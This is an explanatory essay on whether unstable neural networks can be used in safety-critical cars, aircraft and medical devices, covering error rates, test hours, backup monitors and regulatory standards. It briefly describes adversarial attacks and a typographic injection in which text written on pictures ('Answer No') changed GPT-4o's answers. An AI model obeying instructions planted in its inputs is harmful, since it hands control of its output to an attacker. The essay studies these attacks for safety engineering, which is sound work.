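$$\Psi(Ax) = x, \qquad \Psi(Ax + Az) = x + z.$$

Its output moves by $\|z\|$ while its input moves by only $\|Az\|$, so its Lipschitz constant is at least

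$$\frac{\|z\|}{\|Az\|}.$$

If a detail such as a lesion has a norm of 1 and changes the measurements by only 0.001, a reconstruction method needs a slope of at least 1,000 to recover it. Measurement noise of 0.001 could then make a lesion appear where there is none, while a method with a smaller slope would miss a real one. This trade-off applies to every reconstruction method, with or without a neural network, and the only way to avoid it is to measure something the lesion affects more strongly.

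Researchers disagree about how much worse networks are than older methods. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) compared ordinary networks with total-variation minimisation, an established method with proven stability, and found the networks resilient to both random noise and deliberately chosen perturbations. The failures that Antun and colleagues found are therefore not inevitable in networks for this task.

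### Probability of use times probability of error

An error rate on a test set combines many kinds of input, and a system in operation may meet them in quite different proportions. To predict its reliability, divide the possible inputs into regions. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an input in use falls into region $i$, and $e_i$ the probability that the network is wrong about an input from that region. Every input lies in exactly one region, so the overall probability of error is

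$$P = \sum_i p_i\, e_i.$$

The probabilities $p_i$ are the operational profile. The table applies the formula to invented figures for a pedestrian detector.

| Conditions | Share of frames | Errors within these conditions | Contribution to $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 95% | 1 in 10 million | 0.095 per million |
| Night or rain | 4.99% | 2 in a million | 0.10 per million |
| Low sun shining into the camera | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1.0 per million |

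The total is about 1.2 errors per million frames, and more than 80% of them occur in conditions that make up one ten-thousandth of the driving. On a route where the sun shines into the camera 1% of the time, the same network would make about 100 errors per million frames.

A blind spot contributes to the sum in the same way as any other error, through the probability that an input will fall into it. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, surveys ways of measuring this near a single input $x$. Instead of asking whether any error exists within some distance, these methods estimate the share of random perturbations that leave the label unchanged. Averaging this share over the operational profile gives a measure for the whole network:

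$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x') = f(x)\}\,\big].$$

Here $x'$ is a randomly perturbed copy of $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the labels agree and 0 otherwise. Some authors call this average "reliability", but it measures only stability. Measuring reliability requires comparing $f(x')$ with the true label of $x'$, as the sum over regions does. The perturbations must also resemble those that occur in use. Random noise in every pixel is easy to generate, but it doesn't reproduce how an image changes when the camera turns slightly.

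Even a correct $P$ describes only the network. As Zhao stresses, safety is a property of the whole system, and not every wrong label leads to harm. An engineer also has to express the result as a rate of dangerous failures per hour if the system runs continuously, like a car's perception, or as a probability of failure each time it has to act if it waits for a signal, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant.

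### A camera at 30 frames a second

Suppose that a network makes one error in a million frames. At 30 frames a second, this gives

$$30 \times 3600 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.11$$

errors an hour, or one about every nine hours. If a single error were enough to cause an accident, nobody could use the network. A designer can instead let the car react only when the network gives the same answer several times in a row. If errors are independent, three in a row begin with a probability of $10^{-18}$ at any given frame, which is about once in $10^{13}$ hours.

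Now suppose that errors still begin at a rate of one in a million frames, but each has a one-half probability of continuing into the next frame. A quarter of them last for at least three frames, so three errors in a row occur about 0.03 times an hour, or once every 37 hours. Requiring three consecutive frames now reduces the error rate by a factor of four, compared with $10^{12}$ when errors were independent.

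*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a tracker loses track of a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and a crash becomes unavoidable after five more. The table shows how often runs of nine and fourteen misses would occur.

| Chance that an error continues into the next frame | Three in a row, per hour | Fourteen in a row, per hour |
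|---|---|---|
| One in a million (independent errors) | $10^{-13}$ | $10^{-79}$ |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.00001 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.09 |

If an error has a 50% chance of continuing at each step, runs of fourteen occur about as often as IEC 61508 allows dangerous failures at its lowest integrity level. Crashes are rarer still, because a run causes one only if a stopped car is ahead. If the chance of continuing is 90%, runs of fourteen are about 2,000 times as frequent. This change in how long errors last therefore affects the rate far more than a tenfold change in how often they begin.

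Designers can't simply make a system wait longer before it gives up on a missing object. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, keeps a recently confirmed object for up to two frames after the detector loses it. Waiting five or eight frames made the results worse, because the system kept reporting objects in places they had already left.

### How much testing would be enough

If dangerous failures occur at random, Zakrzewski's formula for the number of random tests also works for hours of operation. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $\lambda$ an hour, a tester must see no failure in $T$ hours, where

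$$T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

Road tests can support a modest reliability claim but not a very strong one. To support a claim of $10^{-9}$ failures an hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners, a test must run for about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand vehicles running day and night would need over 340 years to do that. A claim at the lowest level of IEC 61508 needs 300,000 hours, which the same vehicles could complete in under two weeks.

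Human drivers fall between the two. The NTSB told the Senate that crashes killed 36,560 people on US roads in 2018, but people drove an enormous number of miles that year. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

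The formula assumes that test conditions match the operational profile and that the software doesn't change during testing. Retraining the network can move its blind spots, so hours driven with the old version count for less, or for nothing if the designer can't show that the new version is at least as good.

Testing the network on stored images is much faster. About 3 million independently drawn images, all answered correctly, would show, with 95% confidence, that it errs on fewer than one in a million. A 28-hour drive also yields 3 million frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the whole drive might include only one period of low sun, so it provides far less evidence than 3 million independent images would.

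An engineer can save some effort by testing each region separately and combining the results with the formula for $P$. Rare but difficult conditions then get enough tests without years of waiting for them to occur. However, the method depends on a complete list of regions, because a condition nobody thought of has no $p_i$ and no tests. Uber's design did not account for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and more hours of testing on the conditions it did cover would not have revealed the omission.

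### Does the nearest error matter if nobody is looking for it?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most work on small perturbations is not based on a realistic attacker. If there is no attacker, they would judge a system by its errors on inputs it is likely to receive. On this view, an error at a distance of 0.1 is harmless if it occurs once in the lifetime of the universe. Zhao similarly links worst-case distance to security and the probability of error to safety.

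Others treat a nearby error as a warning sign. Ford and colleagues found a relation between errors under random noise and the distance to the nearest error, which supports this view and also shows how close an error must be to matter. Suppose a camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 2.5 grey levels, to every value, and the decision boundary is flat. The table gives the chance that the noise moves one frame across the boundary.

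| Distance to the boundary | Chance per frame | Errors per hour at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 in 740 | 146 |
| 0.05 | 3 in 10 million | 0.03 |
| 0.14 | less than 1 in $10^{43}$ | practically none |

For sensor noise, then, only distances up to about 0.05 matter, so moving the boundary from 0.14 to 1 gains nothing. This depends on the boundary being flat. If it were not, a certificate of 0.14 would not be enough, because noise of this size typically moves a large photograph by a total of about 4.

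But cameras produce other changes besides noise, and the warning is less reliable for those. A one-pixel shift has a far larger norm than the smallest change that causes an error, and a different direction. The adversarially trained network in Shankar's test also did worse on video than an ordinary one. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models are more often right when their answers stay the same under small shifts and rewordings, which supports measuring stability under ordinary changes directly. An engineer who has time for only one measurement should choose that over the distance to the nearest error.

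### How an attacker changes the sum

An attacker doesn't draw inputs from the operational profile. If attackers control a share $a$ of the inputs and can bring about any region in a set $S$, the probability of error becomes

$$P = (1-a)\sum_i p_i\, e_i \;+\; a\,\max_{i \in S} e_i.$$

In the invented example with the low sun, suppose attackers control one frame in 10,000. If they can only shine a lamp into the camera, with the same effect as the sun, they add one error per million frames and nearly double the total. If they can steer the input into a blind spot where the network is always wrong, they add 100 errors per million frames, even though ordinary traffic would never have reached that spot.

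An attack also defeats the other two protections. The attacker can choose a perturbation that stays effective from frame to frame, so requiring several frames in a row helps little, and the same attack may work on every car that runs the same software. Past driving is almost no help in estimating $a$, because the number of attacks depends on people's decisions and may jump once someone publishes a method. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists published attacks on traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, lidar and lane tracing, among other targets.

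Worst-case distance is the right kind of measure here only if the attacker has to keep the change small. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Vision-language models are open to an even simpler attack. When Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote instructions such as "Answer No" across pictures in red, at least one of the instructions changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of the pictures. Even a small sticker is a large change by the usual measure, the Euclidean norm. If it covers 1% of a 224 × 224 photograph and alters each colour value there by half the available range, the change has a norm of about 19, far beyond any certificate reported for such photographs.

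## 2018 to 2026: how standards and system designs deal with unstable networks

The usual reply to the 2014 argument starts from the fact that a car need not act on every label its network returns. Safety belongs to the whole system, which can be safe with an unreliable part if other parts catch the errors before they do harm. Standards and laws written since 2018 mostly reflect this view. They call for evidence that a network is robust enough for its use, but the main ones set no distance within which the label must stay the same. European aviation regulators do keep networks out of the functions whose failure would be worst, for better reasons than James gave.

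### A network with a checked backup

Lui Sha described the best-known design of this kind in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system while a simple, thoroughly checked one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system.

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle. Ten times a second, a network proposes an acceleration $u$. The backup controller can only brake, with deceleration $b$. If the car's speed is $v$ and the obstacle is a distance $d$ away, the backup can stop in time as long as

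$$\frac{v^2}{2b} \le d.$$

The monitor accepts the network's proposal only if this will still be true at the end of the next time step, which lasts $\tau$ seconds:

$$\frac{(v+u\tau)^2}{2b} \;\le\; d - v\tau - \tfrac{1}{2}u\tau^2.$$

Otherwise the car brakes. Suppose $v$ is 18 metres per second (about 40 miles an hour), $b$ is 7 metres per second squared and $\tau$ is 0.1 seconds. The network mistakes a pedestrian for clear road and outputs a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away, the monitor allows the command, because after 0.1 seconds of acceleration the car would need 23.7 metres to stop and would have 28.2 left. If the pedestrian is 25 metres away, the car would have only 23.2 metres left, so the monitor blocks the command and the car brakes, stopping 1.9 metres short of the pedestrian.

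Braking reduces the stopping distance and the remaining gap by the same amount in each step, so once the first condition holds, it holds until the car stops. This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the car would not hit the obstacle even if the network's output jumped at every input or an attacker chose it. This contradicts James's last premise, that nothing else in the system can make up for the instability.

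The proof depends on $b$ and $d$. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 40.5 metres to stop. A monitor designed for 7 metres per second squared and set to brake at 25 metres would let the car hit the pedestrian at about 11 metres per second. The designer can assume the lower figure everywhere, but the car will brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

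The distance is harder to obtain reliably. If it comes from a network that detects pedestrians in the camera image, any pedestrian the network misses will be missing from the monitor's input as well as the controller's. The design therefore works best for networks like those of ACAS Xu, which choose an action from a few measured quantities, and helps much less when the network has to detect what is there, as in James's example. Radar or lidar can supply a separate distance, but the monitor is then only as reliable as that sensor.

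The backup also needs a safe action. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and even stopping can go wrong. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. The taxi stopped, but its software mistook the crash for a side impact. The fallback relied on this mistake and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

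### Restricting the conditions

Another safeguard is to use an unreliable network only where it works well. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats the ODD as a key part of the developer's safety argument, since it also determines which data the developer must collect.

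EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, explains in its Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) how to set the limits of a network's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to work in. The developer lists parameters such as brightness, contrast or blur from a vibrating camera, and gives each a range, which may depend on the other parameters. The network can be limited to a narrower range of weather than the aircraft. The system has to monitor whether it is still inside the ODD and detect inputs unlike those it was developed for.

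Restricting a network to an operational design domain (ODD) makes its inputs more predictable but does not make the network stable around them. The restriction therefore protects well against fog or low sun, but poorly against blind spots. A photograph altered by two grey levels has practically the same brightness, contrast and blur as the original, so it lies inside any ODD that contains the original.

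Testing the whole ODD is also hard. EASA expects the developer to evaluate performance for all pairs of parameters. With 20 parameters divided into five ranges each, this means testing 4,750 combinations of two ranges, which is manageable, but there are about 95 trillion combinations of all 20. A test that covers every pair could miss a failure that occurs only with low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian with a bicycle at the same time.

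### Shared errors and confident mistakes

Many monitors check the network itself and may reject low-confidence answers or inputs that look unlike the training data. Neither check reliably detects blind spots, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong label and an altered input can look ordinary. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten proposed detectors they tested, using attacks designed for the purpose.

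Even without an attacker, this kind of monitor may catch most errors and still be hard to use. Suppose a network errs on one frame in a million, and the monitor catches 99% of the errors but also rejects one correct frame in 10,000. At 30 frames a second, it raises about 11 false alarms an hour, and only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. If every alarm made the car brake hard, the braking would be more dangerous than the errors it was meant to guard against. Designers are therefore tempted to delay or ignore such alarms, as Uber's engineers did in Tempe.

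Redundancy has a similar weakness. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with a fraction $\beta$ of the failures that affect both parts at once:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p = 1/10{,}000$ and $\beta = 10\%$, both detectors fail together about once in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. Making either detector slightly better then hardly helps, so the designer has to reduce $\beta$.

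Software engineers learned long before deep learning that programs written separately don't necessarily fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students separately write 27 versions of one program and ran a million tests on each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on similar data have even more in common than those programs did. In the brightness test by Jung and colleagues, Qwen and GPT-5.5 both changed their answers on the same picture more than one and a half times as often as they would have if the changes were independent.

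Using different kinds of sensor is better than running different networks on the same camera. Low sun dazzles a camera but not a radar, and an adversarial pattern of colours doesn't affect a lidar. But heavy rain degrades several sensors at once, and a mistake in the software they share can undo the advantage, as when Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg in good time but didn't brake for her.

### Putting the argument in writing

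A developer who relies on other parts of the system to make up for the network's errors has to show that they do, usually with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. The table sets these out for the braking car, starting with the top claim that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle.

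| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The backup stops in time if distance and grip are as assumed | Mathematical proof | The program differs from the formula |
| The sensors measure the distance to every obstacle | Tests on a track and on roads | An object reflects the signal poorly |
| The brakes achieve the assumed deceleration | Tyre and brake tests | There is ice on the road |
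| The car leaves the road safely when conditions exceed the ODD | Tests of the fallback | Conditions change too fast |

No line requires the driving network to be stable. If a camera network measured the distance, the second claim would include that network's stability, and the evidence for that claim would be much weaker than the proof of the first.

Lee and colleagues argue that classical safety cases fit AI poorly because they assume that engineers specified the behaviour in advance, that the same input always produces the same output, and that the system stays fixed after approval. Large language models violate all three assumptions, and their suppliers may update them without the system owner's control. The criticism applies less to a neural network that processes camera images with frozen weights, since it mostly satisfies the last two assumptions. But its behaviour is still not fully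 specified, and a carmaker that retrains its network every few weeks also has to keep revising the safety case.

### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA's concept paper has the most detailed requirements on stability. It covers systems that assist people, and systems that act on their own while a person can override them. EASA separates stability under ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, from robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow. The developer has to:

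- analyse how far changes to the training data or the random starting weights affect the result;
- verify that the trained network is stable throughout the ODD, including edge cases;
- test it in adverse conditions, on inputs from outside the ODD, and on adversarial examples;
- repeat the stability and robustness checks on the version that will run on the aircraft.

EASA does not specify a norm, distance or permitted failure rate for these checks. It suggests testing the trained network with adversarial examples, but not the final version converted for aircraft hardware. This is a gap, because the conversion often involves rounding the network's weights, and an adversarial example for one version may not work on the other. A separate objective partly fills this gap by requiring the developer to show, probably with formal methods, that the conversion preserved the network's properties.

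EASA does not require a proof of stability. It calls formal methods promising but, given the research at the time, "limited to local evaluations". It suggests that developers use these methods to search for adversarial examples and then retrain the network on any they find. This is a form of adversarial training, so it does not guarantee stability.

It comes closer to a proof when it asks for a limit on how much worse the network may do on new data than on its training data. One formula in the paper limits this gap to

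$$\sqrt{\frac{D \ln(2n/D) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $D$ measures how many different patterns the type of network could fit, and $\delta$ is the chance that the limit fails. If $D$ is one million, 10 million images give a limit of about 55 percentage points, which is useless. Getting it down to one point takes about 120 billion images. EASA accepts that such limits are usually too loose for large networks and suggests a large separate test set instead. Even a tight limit would concern average error, not the distance to the nearest one.

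EASA's firmest restriction is that it will initially accept no learned components that contain items at assurance level A or B. Aircraft engineers assign a level to each piece of software or hardware, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, EASA accepts only level D.

EASA also rules out reducing the level of any item within such a component. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can often develop a part to a lower level if an independent part protects against its failure. On a literal reading, EASA does not allow this for a network, however good its backup is. This seriously limits the system-level reply, although EASA intends to revisit the restriction as experience grows.

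The reply is stronger for software tools used on the ground. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, with training and a way to recover.

The concept paper is guidance, not law. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn its approach into detailed specifications. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers the same two levels of autonomy, and that EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. At the end of May 2026, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed only one proposal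 from that year, which concerned aerodromes. In June, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds systems that operate without a person present, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

American regulators have asked for less so far. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes planned work and includes no stability test. It separates "learned" systems, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" systems, which adapt in use. The same distinction troubled NASA's flight-control engineers. Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee to write ARP6983/ED-324, a common process for certifying such systems. EASA expected to refine its own guidance as that work progressed.

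### Cars, medical devices and the AI Act

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose. Developers look for known and unknown hazardous scenarios and have to justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to AI and lists robustness among the properties that may matter for safety. Under both documents, a network's failure on certain inputs matters if it contributes to an unreasonable risk, so the manufacturer has to estimate how often those inputs would occur in ordinary driving.

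ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the only one of these documents devoted to proving robustness. It sets out how to choose and apply formal methods, including to check whether an output stays the same over a region of inputs. But the user picks the region, and the standard doesn't specify which systems need a proof.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this, so the law recognizes safeguards at the system level. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness and leaves how to measure it to future benchmarks.

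Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own safety laws. Regulators must instead take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. EASA published NPA 2025-07 in response to this duty.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. It recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients, reporting results for subgroups, and monitoring performance after release. It lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the security threats, but doesn't specify how large a change to an input a device should tolerate or what error rate is acceptable.

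| Document | Evidence about stability | Who sets the limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Tests across the ODD | Developer, subject to EASA's approval | Guidance, 2024 |
| FAA roadmap | None specified | Nobody yet | Plan, 2024 |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis and tests of scenarios | Manufacturer | Voluntary standard, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A reasoned safety argument | Manufacturer | Voluntary specification, 2024 |
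| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal proof | User of the standard | Voluntary standard, 2023 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not prescribed | Left open as "appropriate" | Law; high-risk duties deferred to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| FDA draft guidance | Validation tests | Developer, subject to FDA review | Draft, January 2025 |

Leaving the number open is reasonable, since no single distance would suit both a fuel gauge and a camera. But it also means that two manufacturers could follow the same standard and accept very different risks, so compliance alone is weak evidence that a network is stable.

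### Deployed and shown to be safe

Driverless taxis now use neural networks, although by the 2014 argument such taxis should not be on the road. James claimed that nobody could rely on these networks, and testing that claim requires safety records, not just evidence that the networks have been deployed.

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In December 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared the company's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, and human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because even a true average of seven claims, about the highest that fits the two observed, would be far below 26.

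Swiss Re's data make this study more independent than a company's own report, but Waymo employees took part in it. Both injury claims were still open. The distance was also much too short to compare deaths. Human drivers would have caused roughly 0.3 deaths over 25.3 million miles, so a record without any would not show that Waymo's cars were safer. Waymo itself later reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles through September 2025, but that distance is still less than half of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

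These figures describe a system with cameras, lidar, radar, detailed maps, restricted areas and remote staff who can advise the car. They support the view that such a system can be safe even though its networks fail on some inputs. They don't show that the networks are stable, or that a car relying on cameras alone would be as safe. They also don't cover a determined attack on the whole fleet.

More AI systems have been approved as medical devices, but on weaker evidence. By January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them after the manufacturer showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues examined 130 approvals and found that 126 relied only on retrospective studies, which test the software on data collected earlier. Such studies can measure accuracy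 well, but they can't show what happens when a doctor acts on the answer, or when a new scanner produces slightly different images.

Aviation has mostly reached only the trial stage. In 2020 Airbus completed a project in which a test airliner took off and landed using cameras and image recognition, with pilots on board. Each of the final six flights included five take-offs and landings. Even if all thirty landings succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than one in ten fail. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European approvals to be for systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect traffic. A crew can check a warning against other instruments, so approving these systems would not show whether a network can be trusted on its own.

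### The case for a ban in the most critical functions

The argument for keeping networks out of level A functions starts from the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and doesn't depend on James's claim about continuity. Nobody can fly enough test hours to show that any software, conventional or not, meets this target. For conventional software, engineers instead write readable requirements, trace every piece of code to one of them, and run tests that exercise every decision in the program.

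None of this is possible for a perception network, because it has no written specification to trace its weights to. As a substitute for exercising every decision in the code, Huang and colleagues describe test measures that count how many neurons a set of inputs activates. But a few images may be enough to switch every neuron on and off while leaving nearly all combinations of neuron states untested. Formal proofs cover only small regions around chosen images, so they don't fill the gap across the whole operational design domain.

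This argument still applies when the network has a backup. If the backup can keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does, the network isn't performing the critical function. In any situation the backup can't handle, safety depends on the network, and nobody has adequate evidence that the network is reliable. Adding a second network helps only if someone can show that the two almost never fail together, because when the permitted failure rate is one in a billion, it is too much for even a tiny fraction of their failures to coincide.

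This argument is strong when applied to perception networks, and it would hold even if adversarial examples had never been found, but it does not justify banning every network. Zakrzewski's proof, for example, bounds the error of his fuel-tank network everywhere in its range. A regulator that accepts the original table should in principle be able to accept the network too, if the proof covers the actual program.

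The argument is also weaker on the road, because human drivers fail far more often than once in a billion hours. If a driverless taxi injures fewer people than the drivers it replaces, banning it until its network is provably stable would lead to more injuries. An airliner's existing flight controls, however, already meet the billion-hour target, so the possible benefit of replacing them with a network that might be slightly better or much worse is small compared with the risk.
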